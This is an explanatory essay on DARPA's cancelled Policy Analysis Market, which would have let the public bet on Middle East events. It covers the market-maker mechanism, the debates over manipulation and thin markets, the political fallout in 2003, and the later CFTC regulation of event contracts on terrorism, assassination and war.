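# The Policy Analysis Market as a cautionary tale for prediction markets and AI forecasting

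## What was the Policy Analysis Market, and how was it cancelled?

The Policy Analysis Market (PAM) was a US government research project that would have let the public bet real money on political, military and economic trends in the Middle East. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the Department of Defense that funds speculative research, paid for it through a programme called FutureMAP (Futures Markets Applied to Prediction). Net Exchange, a small company in San Diego, designed and built it with economists from Caltech and George Mason University. On 28 July 2003, two senators attacked the project as a betting parlour for terrorism. DARPA cancelled it the next day, before the market had opened.

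PAM was a prediction market, where people bet on future events and can read the prices as probabilities. The Department of Defense argued in its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) that such prices react quickly to information that only a few participants have, and so might give early warning of a surprise.

Much of the inside detail comes from Robin Hanson, the George Mason economist who invented PAM's trading mechanism. Hanson had a stake in the project, and he is the only source for parts of the story.

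### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $100 if a certain government falls this year and nothing if it survives. If the contract trades at $20, the price implies a 20% chance of a fall. Someone who thinks the true chance is 30% expects the contract to return $30 on average, so they have a reason to buy at $20, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles roughly where nobody sees enough profit in moving it further.

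DARPA's version used a pair of contracts, one that paid $1 if an attack took place and one that paid $1 if it did not. A person who holds both is sure to receive $1, so the two prices should add up to about $1.

Earlier markets gave some reason to expect decent forecasts from the Policy Analysis Market. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a comparison in which an election market at the University of Iowa came closer to the result than concurrent opinion polls 451 times out of 596. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales in six cases out of eight. DARPA wanted to know whether the method would also work for coups, which are very different from elections and printer sales.

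A conditional bet is called off, and the stakes returned, unless a stated condition is met. For example, a contract might pay $100 if serious unrest breaks out in Saudi Arabia, on condition that US troops leave the country. If the troops stay, everyone gets their money back, so traders only need to consider what would happen if the troops left. The price is therefore an estimate of the chance of unrest given a withdrawal. A second contract could cover the same unrest on condition that the troops stay. If the first traded at $40 and the second at $25 (invented figures), traders would think unrest was 15 percentage points more likely with a withdrawal than without one. Decision markets are meant to give officials this kind of comparison when they choose between policies, but the gap would not prove that withdrawal causes unrest, since the same troubles could cause both.

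### Eight countries and their combinations

PAM was to cover Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traders would have forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, as well as US military activity and financial involvement there. The team first planned to cover instability worldwide, but narrowed the plan to one region because the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist's publisher, charged a high price for judging afterwards what had happened in each country.

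The market would also cover a handful of global totals. In June 2003, seven weeks before the cancellation, Polk, Hanson and their fellow designers presented a short conference paper, *The Policy Analysis Market*, which lists five: US share prices, US GDP, world trade, deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. The paper also provides for "special event" contracts, near-term questions with a clear yes or no answer that traders would nominate and the operators would approve or reject. Hanson puts the total at about a hundred base markets.

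The designers cared most about the links between those markets. They wanted traders to be able to bet on how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there, how that would affect neighbouring countries, and how all this might change the price of oil. Polk and colleagues gave the example of an expert on Jordanian politics who has a good idea of how the monarchy would fare if Iraqi resistance to the US military dragged on, but no special knowledge of whether it will. A conditional bet makes better use of that expert's knowledge than a plain market on the monarchy, where the outcome also depends on how long the resistance lasts.

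The number of possible links was a problem. Even if all hundred base markets were simple yes-or-no questions, there would be 9,900 questions of the form "how likely is A, given B?", not counting those involving three or more events. PAM's designers planned for 10,000 traders at full size, or about one per question, but an ordinary bet needs two people who want opposite sides of the same thing at the same time. Economists call a market with too few traders thin, and Polk and colleagues conceded that PAM would be thin even with all 10,000. Hanson described the worst case as an event about which one person knows something and everyone else knows that they know nothing. Nobody sensible will bet against that person, so the price never reflects what they know.

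At the end of the first phase of funding, in 2002, Net Exchange had a dozen students trade for real money over a few days, using a system modelled on the company's earlier markets for exchanging complex packages of goods. The students made about a dozen trades in all, and Hanson calls the test "a serious failure".

The team then compared three mechanisms in laboratory tests at Caltech: a conventional market in single events, a "call market" that collected offers on combinations and searched for sets it could match, and an automated market maker designed by Hanson. In the harder version, six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices. This version used eight yes-or-no variables, which have 256 possible combinations of outcomes, and since the probabilities must add up to one, any 255 of them determine the last.

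Polk and colleagues reported that both combination mechanisms beat the conventional market, and according to Hanson, the market maker was the most accurate. The full study came out years later as *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (2009). Its comparison also included two ways of pooling forecasts that people made alone.

This is modest evidence, because half a dozen students using information given to them by the experimenters are a poor stand-in for thousands of strangers betting on Syria, and because one member of the team had invented the winning mechanism. But the result was encouraging on the narrower engineering question of whether so few people could set so many prices at all. The market maker also had the practical advantage of working with any number of traders, including one. PAM was to open with it as the only way to trade.

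### The automated market maker

A market maker is a dealer who always offers to buy and sell, so traders never have to wait for a partner. In PAM the dealer would have been a computer program. Hanson based it on the scoring rule, an older formula for paying a single forecaster so that they expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster receives a constant plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability they gave to the outcome that happened and b sets the size of the stakes.

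Hanson let people take turns using one such rule. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one and collect the payment due under the rule, provided they pay the previous forecaster what the rule owes for the old one. The newcomer's net gain is b × ln(new probability / old probability) for the outcome that occurs, which is positive if they raised that outcome's probability and negative if they lowered it. The system is a scoring rule when one person takes part and behaves like a market when many do.

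For a question with two outcomes that starts at 50%, the rule amounts to a simple price formula for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens:

price = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

Here q is the number of contracts the program has sold on the event, minus the number sold against the event. At the start q is zero and the price is 50 cents. Each purchase of a contract on the event raises q and so raises the price of the next one.

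Because the price rises as the buyer buys, the first q contracts cost b × ln((e^(q/b) + 1)/2) in total. If b = 100, an arbitrary value and not PAM's, $30 buys about 53 contracts at an average of 57 cents and raises the price from 50% to about 63%. If the event happens, the contracts pay $53, a gain of about $23. If it does not, the buyer loses the $30. A buyer who believes the chance is 63% has no reason to buy more. One who believes it is 90% can keep buying, but moving the price from 50% to 90% means risking $161 to win $59.

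Suppose a second trader thinks 50% was right and moves the price back. That trader wins $30 if the event doesn't happen and loses $23 if it does, which is the opposite of the first trader's position. The two have in effect bet against each other without having to meet or trade at the same time, and the sponsor owes nothing overall.

The sponsor does pay when traders as a group move the price towards the truth. The most it can pay is b × ln 2, or about $69 in the example, which happens if they push the price to certainty and are right. This subsidy for information gives even a lone expert a reason to trade. Allowing bets on combinations adds little to the cost. For the eight laboratory variables, with all 256 outcomes equally likely at the start, the maximum is b × ln 256, which is eight times the figure for one variable and covers every conditional bet among them. The computing becomes unmanageable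 as variables are added, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of outcomes.

PAM had $50,000 for this subsidy, and Hanson says the team therefore limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. As a rough illustration, if the $50,000 were spread evenly over a hundred yes-or-no questions starting at 50%, PAM could lose at most $500 on each, which corresponds to a b of about 720. A $30 purchase would then move a price from 50% to about 52%. PAM's actual figures would have differed because not all its measures were yes-or-no questions.

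### From the first grant to the cancellation

According to Hanson, the idea reached DARPA in 2000 through Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing research programme. DARPA issued its first call for proposals, titled "Electronic Market-Based Decision Support", in May 2001, and by December two small firms, Net Exchange and Neoteric Technologies, had won grants. Neoteric worked with professors at the University of Iowa and had not settled on its topics when the programme ended. Each firm got $100,000 for a six-month first phase. The second phase was worth $750,000 over two years, and Net Exchange won another $100,000 to cover the period between the two phases.

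DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, and put John Poindexter in charge. FutureMAP moved into this office during that year. Poindexter, a retired admiral, had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair. He was convicted of lying to Congress, but another court overturned the verdict. The office also housed Total Information Awareness, a plan to search very large databases for signs of terrorism, which alarmed privacy advocates. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon led the opposition and got a law passed that required the Pentagon to report to Congress on the plan.

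The report arrived on 20 May 2003, with an entry of about two pages on FutureMAP in an appendix. The entry gave "Will terrorists attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year?" as an example of a question a market could answer. It also listed a budget request of $3 million for 2004 and $5 million for 2005. PAM's chief critic therefore learned of it through a dispute about something else.

In June the team began to publicise PAM's website. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had made the site and put some colourful examples of special events in the faint background of a sample trading screen. At their press conference on 28 July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota held up a printout. The transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), records Dorgan reading out four items: the overthrow of Jordan's king, a North Korean missile attack, US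 recognition of Palestine and the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On the Senate floor that day, Dorgan also raised the bioweapons question, which came from the May report (Dorgan, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003). The senators said they were acting now because registration would open in three days.

Accounts of the launch agree on that date, 1 August, but on little else. The Washington Times (2003) reported that 1,000 traders would sign up, that trading would start on 1 October, and that there would be at least 10,000 traders by 1 January. Hanson describes a much smaller launch, in which a hundred testers would start on 1 September, each with $100 from the project, and public trading would not begin until 1 January 2004. In their June paper, the designers had promised live trading in September. The newspapers' dates probably came from PAM's website, because Cisler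 (2003), describing the site in a mailing-list post on 29 July, also mentions trading from 1 October and a cutoff at 1,000 registrants. Hanson explains that doubts about funding shaped the July plan. The Senate had already voted to strip Poindexter's office of its money, but the House had not. The site may have been out of date, though only Hanson's account supports the smaller launch.

Figures for the money already spent also vary. Wyden told reporters that $600,000 had been spent and about $150,000 was still to come, a total almost equal to the second-phase grant. The Washington Times reported that more than $800,000 had been spent.

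On the morning of Tuesday 29 July, Senator John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that he had spoken to the programme's director and that the Pentagon would drop it, as *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (Mark, 2003) reported the same day. Hanson writes that in the day between the attack and the cancellation nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were correct. He is wrong to add that DARPA said nothing, because it issued a written statement on the Monday, which the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003) quoted at length. The statement defended the research and named two open questions: whether people would go on trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate it. On the Tuesday, in DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the agency's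 director gave the same two questions as reasons to stop.

Poindexter resigned within days, with his departure set for 29 August (OODA Loop, 2003). According to Hanson, all research in Poindexter's office ended about two months after the cancellation. In November, Net Exchange announced that it would open PAM itself in March 2004, "free of government involvement", according to Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003).

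## Why did it fail, according to its defenders and its critics?

Much of the anger in July 2003 was moral, but the critics also made practical objections. Senators Wyden and Dorgan objected that amateurs would do the work of intelligence professionals, and that terrorists could use the market to profit from their own attacks or to mislead the government. Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, argued in a Los Angeles Times article, *Terrorism: There's No Futures in It*, that a market with few participants would be easy to manipulate and could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". He also doubted that such a thin market would hold any useful information.

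### Amateurs, and attackers who bet

Hanson answered several of these charges in a chapter of *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, eds., 2006). He responded to the objection about amateurs by arguing that a market should be compared with the committees and agencies that governments already rely on, not with perfection. He claimed that speculative markets had done well in every known head-to-head field comparison with other ways of forecasting. For instance, orange juice futures had improved on official weather forecasts, and racetrack odds had beaten racing experts. But coups are planned in secret, unlike horse races, so this record is only weak evidence about how well markets would forecast Middle Eastern politics.

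Daniel (2003), a blogger who traded on betting exchanges, raised a different problem a week after the cancellation. *Hayekian markets reconsidered* questioned what anyone would do if the price of a Saudi attack suddenly shot up. Daniel argued that no leader could take a country to war on the basis of a market price, and that the price would only prompt more analysis by the agencies that had just got Iraq wrong. Daniel did think a working market might give junior CIA officials a way to signal what they really believed. The objection has less force against conditional bets, which bear on a choice that officials already face.

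To the concern that attackers could profit by betting, Hanson answers that PAM would not have taken bets on the details of individual attacks, and that its limit of a few tens of dollars per bet left little to win. More generally, he argues that sabotage is a poor way to make money in a market. Prices move for many reasons, so a saboteur needs repeated successes to be confident of a profit, and people with money must find skilled saboteurs without being caught.

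As of 2006, Hanson knew of nobody who had used financial markets to profit from sabotage. The closest case was that of Roger Duronio, an employee of the stockbroker PaineWebber. In 2002, he put $20,000 into options that would pay if the company's shares fell, then set off a destructive program in a thousand of its computers. The shares did not fall, and the police soon caught him.

Hanson concedes that people have committed murder for life insurance, and that sabotage becomes a bigger worry when one person can directly cause the event. A single bomber would struggle to shift PAM's quarterly index of Jordan's stability, but one gunman could assassinate Yasser Arafat, which was one of the sample items on PAM's website. The main protection against sabotage for contracts like that was that the stakes were small.

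### Would manipulators have misled the government?

Hanson's reply on manipulation is more surprising. People who try to mislead a prediction market should, on average, make it more accurate.

Manipulating a prediction market gives informed traders a chance to profit. Suppose the true chance of a coup is 20%, and a contract pays $100 if it happens. An enemy who wants Washington to relax sells the contract until its price drops to $5. Anyone who knows the true chance can then pay $5 for a contract worth $20 on average. Economists call people who trade for reasons unrelated to information "noise traders", and manipulators are among them. Informed traders make their money from noise traders, so if they expect manipulation, they bet more on what they already know and have a financial incentive to find out more.

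*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a standard model of financial trading. The manipulator wants the price to be close to a target, and his loss grows with the square of the distance between them. The other traders do not know the target, but they can allow for its average value in advance, so that average does not affect prices. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more traders can gain by trading on good information, which can make prices more accurate on average.

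In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson separates the effect of a manipulator's trade when everyone else's behaviour is fixed from its effect once others have adjusted to the prospect of manipulation. Manipulation helps only through that adjustment, which requires somebody who knows better, or can find out, and has enough money to trade against the manipulator. PAM's bet limits would have restrained both manipulators and the experts correcting them.

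Hanson also acknowledges that a more accurate market might not make people safer. Terrorists might manipulate the market only for their biggest attacks, so it could be right more often and still miss the attacks that mattered most. This is very close to the false sense of security that Stiglitz warned about. Hanson suggests having traders estimate how much harm an attack would do, not just whether one will occur.

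Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in the laboratory in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Their subjects had only partial information about the value of the asset they traded. In some sessions, the experimenters gave certain traders a reason to push up the median price by tying a bonus to it. These manipulators did bid higher, but the other traders responded by changing the prices at which they would accept an offer, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

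That result doesn't hold for every laboratory market. In later experiments, well-funded traders whose only aim was to manipulate prices destroyed the information in those prices and misled people who were using them to forecast. A careful observer could still have learned something from the bids and offers that nobody had accepted.

The largest test outside the laboratory came much later, in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets on Manifold, a website where people trade in a currency that, at the time, they could donate to charity but not cash out. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one they bought until the price had risen by five percentage points, in another they pushed it down by five, and in the third they did nothing. They excluded markets that would have cost more than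 about $2 to move this far or that had fewer than ten traders.

The trades opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the first two groups. Other traders only partly closed the gap, which was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In markets with more traders than the median, traders reversed 33% of the shock in the first week, compared with 17% in the rest. Prices also seemed to recover faster where the forecasting site Metaculus listed the same question, though the evidence for this was weaker.

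Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the exercise in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and other traders again only partly reversed the change over the six days with full data.

Their explanation is that traders learn from prices. Someone with no strong view who sees 55% instead of 50% supposes that another trader has information. In their simulations, traders who rely entirely on the price never correct it. Traders with their own views may lack the money or the willingness to take risks needed to push the price all the way back.

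These results are compatible with Hanson and Oprea's claim, which is about average accuracy when traders expect manipulation. The Manifold experiment measured how long an unexplained push lasts, and traders there probably had little reason to expect one. The 2006 result is the better guide where traders have good information of their own and know that some of the others may be trying to mislead them. Many of PAM's questions, though, would have had quiet markets where most people had little to go on except the price, and the 2025 result fits those better. PAM might have had one advantage over Manifold, because after the senators' press conference every trader would have been watching for manipulation.

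Officials would also have been watching for manipulation, and their suspicion could have made PAM less useful even if Hanson was right that manipulation would not harm the prices. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (2022), Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that people in the role of managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Mere suspicion also led them to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market.

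### Too few traders and too many questions

A member of PAM's own team supports the charge that it would be thin. John Ledyard, a Caltech economist who worked on its laboratory tests, argues in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock that markets for policy analysis will usually be thin because a useful analysis needs so many contracts. If a price implies that a policy will fail, officials still need separate prices for each version of each clause to find out which clause to change, and the number of contracts grows exponentially. Ledyard counts 180 yes-or-no questions in PAM, which have 2^180 possible combinations of answers, a 55-digit number.

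Another difficulty arises when the government acts on the prices. Suppose traders push the chance of a coup to 75%, Washington responds by preventing it, and everyone who bet on the coup loses their money. Next time they will keep their information to themselves. DARPA named this problem as one of two open questions when it cancelled the project. Ledyard's solution is a conditional bet, which in this example would be a bet that a coup will happen if Washington does nothing. But each added condition requires more contracts, which leaves fewer traders for each.

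Ledyard's account of the laboratory tests is also less favorable than the designers' June 2003 paper. In the conventional markets, the final prices were worse than the forecasts that individuals made alone, so an official would have done better to ask one participant chosen at random. In the harder, eight-variable version, the call market was no improvement. Hanson's market maker did clearly better, but its prices were still less accurate than what a single participant could in theory have worked out from their own information.

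Ledyard concludes that policy markets need new designs, and sees the market maker as a promising one. In an ordinary market, a trader who alone has some information can earn more by buying slowly, as if on a hunch, because a confident bid would warn off sellers. The market maker's scoring rule removes this incentive to hold back.

Daniel thought the problem was more fundamental than PAM's design. Wheat futures work because farmers need to sell and bakers need to buy, and both know a lot about wheat. Speculators come to trade with them. Only terrorists have a comparable need to bet on more terrorism. PAM's $50,000 subsidy partly answers this objection, but it would not have paid for much research on Syria. Daniel also admitted having trouble reconciling the theory with the success of the Iowa election markets.

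The same critic doubted that PAM was close to ready. Commenting as "dsquared" on a blog post at Econlib (2005), Daniel pointed out that the website had consisted of five static pages, and asked about routine details that real exchanges publish, such as who guarantees the bets, how winnings are taxed and how disputes are settled. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software, made good progress on many of these issues and was on track to deliver. Hanson understandably declined to dig out the paperwork 18 months after the cancellation, so these claims rest on Hanson's word.

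### Why did it die in a day?

None of these arguments had time to affect the cancellation in July 2003. Many defenders blamed poor public relations. The team had put lurid examples on its website, nobody had prepared Congress, and the press repeated the senators' description before anyone could correct it.

Hanson looked for evidence of this in the press coverage. For a 2005 draft, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, independent raters scored 396 articles on a seven-point scale for how favourable an impression each gave of PAM. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a writer was well informed. Articles were more favourable if they mentioned somebody with first-hand knowledge, came out longer after the scandal, had more words, were news rather than opinion, or appeared in periodicals that were more prestigious or published less often.

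All six signs predicted a better impression, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *terrorism futures*. Hanson's statistical model implied that a 2,000-word news article that mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly 100 days later would be solidly favourable. A 2007 version of the study used eleven signs.

Econlib thought the natural interpretation was that journalists liked PAM more as they learned more about it. A reader named Bob Knaus suggested in the comments that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. There are other reasons to doubt Econlib's interpretation. The people with first-hand knowledge were mostly those who had built PAM, so a journalist who mentioned one had probably heard the case for it. Writers who returned to the subject months later may have done so because they thought the first reports were unfair. And a journalist could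 learn that PAM was not a betting shop for terrorists without learning anything about thin markets. The study suggests that the first wave of coverage was badly informed, but it is much weaker evidence of whether PAM would have worked.

Another explanation is John Poindexter's reputation. It accounts well for how the trouble started, with Wyden's campaign against Total Information Awareness, and the project might have gone unnoticed in another office. But the senators could make their case just by reading out the sample bets, with little need to bring up Poindexter.

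Money probably does more to explain how quickly PAM was cancelled. It was a project of about $1 million, and no industry depended on it. A weapons programme has contractors and jobs in many congressional districts, and its supporters would have lobbied Senator Warner within hours. PAM had only a small company in San Diego and some professors to defend it, so dropping it was the easiest way for the Pentagon to end the bad publicity.

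Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock (not the Paul Tetlock who co-edited *Information Markets*) may help explain the disgust. He studies "taboo trade-offs", in which people weigh something sacred, such as a life, against money. In one experiment, published with colleagues in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator choosing between saving a child's life and spending the money on other hospital needs. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who went on to save the child, which suggests that they objected to the deliberation itself.

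Senator Barbara Boxer's response to PAM fits this explanation closely. Hahn and Tetlock quote her as wanting to "end the careers of whoever it was thought that up". If disgust was the main problem, better publicity would not have saved the market, because even an accurate description would include people making money when a king was overthrown. However, the press study is slight evidence against disgust being the whole explanation, since longer and later articles were more favorable, though perhaps the disgust was real but wore off.

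### What advocates learned

People's advice after the market failed depended on which explanation they accepted. Some of it concerned wording, and advocates spoke of "information markets" or "prediction markets" and avoided "betting" and "terrorism futures". This approach treats the problem as one of presentation and does not change who trades or what they trade on.

Hahn and Tetlock thought it foolish to introduce a new way of making government decisions by starting with the hardest case. Hanson gave similar advice in a 2007 article on PAM, *A Thwarted Experiment in the Use of Prediction Markets for Public Policy*. He recommended succeeding first in uncontroversial settings, then using the reputation earned there to introduce the idea in difficult ones. This is also mostly advice about presentation, although a track record is real evidence. That evidence may not apply to the harder cases,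 however. A company's success in forecasting printer sales does not show that a market would work when enemies want to mislead it, or when very few people know anything about the question.

Other proposals would have changed the market itself, such as Hanson's suggestion of estimating the harm from attacks, or limits on who can trade and how much they can gain from a bad outcome. A commenter at Econlib suggested selling terrorism contracts as insurance, so that a company with $100 million of property could buy contracts that paid that amount after a major attack. This would sound more respectable and bring in customers who need to trade, whom Daniel had found missing. Daniel was unconvinced because if nobody will sell $100 million of terrorism insurance, probably nobody will take the other side of the contracts either.

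By 2026, Hanson had come to think that the resistance had a deeper cause in people's resentment of markets that compete with prestigious authorities. The 2006 chapter hints at this when it warns that managers may punish staff whose trades contradict an official forecast, and recommends anonymous trading. If he is right, the senators' complaint about amateurs was partly about status, and a gentler name or a safer first topic would not have resolved it. A good forecasting record might even increase the resistance, because an accurate market embarrasses more experts. The theory is hard to test, and it is comforting for an inventor because it lets him treat rejection as a sign that his invention works.

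## Did the law on event contracts inherit the fears of 2003, and have those fears come true?

In 2010, seven years after PAM's cancellation, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, the power to ban event contracts on terrorism, assassination and war. "Event contract" is the legal name for a tradable contract that pays according to whether something happens. The power, known as the special rule, is part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

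### The special rule and its author

The special rule partly restored a power the CFTC had lost, as the agency recounts in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Until 2000, an exchange had to show that each new futures contract would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then dropped that requirement, and an exchange can now certify for itself that a contract is legal and list it the next business day. Under the special rule, the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency adds by regulation. After such a finding, no registered exchange may list the contract.

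According to the CFTC, the only discussion of the rule in the legislative record is a short exchange on the Senate floon 15 July 2010 between Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, who wrote the rule and chaired the Agriculture Committee, and Dianne Feinstein of California. Lincoln wanted to prevent markets that "would allow citizens to profit from devastating events" and to stop people gambling through futures markets. *Lincoln-Feinstein Colloquy Reveals that CFTC Should Prohibit Event Derivatives Contracts* (Hamilton, 2010) summarises the rest of the argument. Lincoln accepted that terrorism, war and hijacking are real commercial risks for many businesses, but objected that a contract to hedge them would also be a bet on a threat to national security. Feinstein answered that firms worried about such threats could buy insurance.

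This is close to what Wyden and Dorgan said about PAM, and both Lincoln and Feinstein were in the Senate in July 2003. But neither Hamilton's summary nor the CFTC's history of the rule mentions PAM. One web page, Apparently's *Prediction Markets*, claims that PAM helped convince Congress to act, but it also attributes the rule to the wrong section of the Dodd-Frank Act, so it is weak evidence.

Congress had more recent reasons than PAM to worry about event contracts. In March 2010 an exchange asked the CFTC to approve futures on a film's opening-weekend takings, and Congress banned box-office futures in the same Act. In their discussion, the two senators also talked about speculation in derivatives before the financial crisis and about bets on the Super Bowl. The concerns of 2010 match those of 2003, but the evidence does not show that PAM led to the rule.

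Lincoln has since changed her position on sports. In 2010 she said that contracts on events like the Super Bowl "would be used solely for gambling". In a letter to the CFTC from the Lincoln Policy Group (2025), she wrote that such events have "strong commercial value". Smiley (2026) points out in *Taking Stock Of The Prediction Market Comments* that Lincoln is now a registered lobbyist whose clients have included the prediction market Kalshi. Her position on violence has hardly changed. In an April 2026 letter quoted by the CFTC, she still wanted to prohibit "direct references to specific acts of terrorism, named-individual assassinations, military operations".

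### How Kalshi won on elections

The CFTC turned the special rule into a regulation in 2011 and made it stricter than the statute. Congress had written that the agency "may" find a contract contrary to the public interest. Under the regulation, exchanges "shall not list" any contract that involves, relates to or references one of the listed activities. The agency banned contracts twice, both times over elections, and each time it still made a separate finding about the public interest.

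In 2023, the CFTC issued its second ban, on Kalshi's contracts about which party would control each house of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC argued that trading the contracts amounted to gaming, because it meant staking money on an election, and to illegal activity, because many states prohibit that. It also found that the contracts were not useful for hedging or pricing and might damage the integrity of elections.

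Kalshi sued, arguing that what a contract "involves" depends on the event it pays out on, not on the act of trading it. In 2024 a federal district court in Washington agreed. The CFTC's reading fits the rest of the list badly, because nobody commits terrorism or starts a war by trading a contract. For terrorism and war, "involve" has to refer to the event. Kalshi's contracts therefore involved elections and party control, which are not on the list. The court did not decide whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president.

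Kalshi's victory did not help contracts on PAM's subjects, because although an election is not a game, a contract on an assassination clearly involves assassination. Kalshi does not want to contest this. According to Smiley, its co-founder Luana Lopes Lara asked the CFTC in 2026 for broad freedom to list event contracts, but with "firm lines where appropriate" around terrorism, assassination, war and casino-style gaming.

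In 2024 the CFTC proposed to ban every contract in the listed categories and to count elections as gaming. Under new leadership, the CFTC (2026) withdrew that proposal in February, and in June it proposed nearly the opposite. The new proposal adopts the court's reading of "involve", so that a contract is covered only if its payout depends on whether, or to what extent, something happens within a listed activity. The agency would judge each covered contract separately. Elections would fall outside the rule. Sports would count as gaming, but the CFTC would usually allow bets on who wins.

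The CFTC approved the final version of that rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule contains no automatic ban, but that the agency expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in the "overwhelming majority of cases".

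As written, this is softer than the 2011 regulation. The CFTC must begin a review within ten days of a contract's listing and send the exchange its written concerns by day 15. The exchange can respond with changes or safeguards, and the Commission has until day 90 to issue an order, unless the exchange requests or agrees to more time. Without an order, the contract can stay listed. A contract on a terrorist attack could therefore trade for some days before the CFTC objected, and the protection depends on the CFTC being willing to object. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC's current leadership had not opened a review of any event contract as of June 2026.

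Gambling is the only one of Lincoln's two worries from 2010 that has become widespread on the registered exchanges. Their prediction markets traded more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC, and sports reportedly make up more than 85% of the volume on Kalshi.

### PAM's own bets under the new rule

The special rule would not have applied to PAM as DARPA planned it, because the rule covers registered exchanges and clearing houses, and PAM would have run under the Department of Defense. The rule could apply to Net Exchange's later plan to open the market without the government, since a company that offers event contracts to the general public now has to register with the CFTC. Suppose Net Exchange had registered and tried to list PAM's items today, under the June proposal's definition.

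A contract on Yasser Arafat's assassination is the easiest case, and the CFTC would almost certainly block it because of its subject. It would also have trouble meeting a separate requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, since one gunman could decide the result. A contract on a North Korean missile attack would fall under war, although one on a missile test might not. The bioweapons question in the Pentagon's May 2003 report is plainly about terrorism.

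Whether the list covers a contract on the overthrow of Jordan's king depends on the contract's terms. If it pays out whether the king is assassinated, toppled in a civil war or pressured into abdicating, its settlement depends partly on listed activities. A bloodless coup is harder to classify, because the category of illegal activity refers to US federal and state law, not Jordanian law.

Net Exchange could avoid the problem by excluding every violent route and paying only if, say, the king negotiated an abdication. But the price would then leave out the outcomes that officials most need to know about. They might see a price of 3% and feel reassured while a civil war was becoming likely.

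Contracts on US recognition of Palestine, the other example Dorgan read out, raise no difficulty under the special rule because recognition is ordinary diplomacy. PAM's quarterly forecasts of economic growth also raise none. Whether its measures of political instability and military activity would pass depends on what they counted. An index built from strikes and cabinet resignations would probably pass, but one built from bombings would partly measure the extent of terrorism.

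The same goes for PAM's global totals. Contracts on US share prices, US GDP and world trade are safe, but those on deaths from terrorism and US military deaths are not. The June proposal left room for contracts on crime rates in a general area over an extended period. A worldwide total of terrorism deaths is similar to a crime rate in that most individual attacks would barely change it. However, the Congressional Research Service describes that exception only for illegal activity, and reports that the CFTC thought contracts on terrorism "highly likely" to be against the public interest.

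Some conditional bets would also be hard to defend. The designers' example was a bet on Jordan's monarchy that would be refunded unless Iraqi resistance dragged on. The CFTC could reasonably conclude that the bet's settlement depends on war, even though the question is about Jordanian politics. A bet on Saudi unrest if US troops withdrew would be easier to defend.

PAM might have tried to qualify as a research project. CFTC staff have agreed not to recommend action against two small non-profit markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limit how much each trader can risk. PAM's small bets would have suited such limits. But PredictIt's permission covers only economic indicators and political questions "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination". A Middle East market could probably operate on those terms, but would have to leave out most of the violence that DARPA wanted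 to forecast.

### Insiders, and a weather station

The special rule has not stopped people betting on war. In 2026 they bet on Iran through Polymarket, whose international site is outside the US system of registered exchanges. Polymarket also took bets on the fate of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president whom US forces captured. The Justice Department charged a US soldier with trading on advance knowledge of that operation, and the CFTC also brought insider-trading charges over the Maduro trades, as Smiley reports.

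These charges allege insider trading (trading on confidential information that one has a duty to protect) rather than sabotage. The soldier allegedly bet on a raid that the government was already planning.

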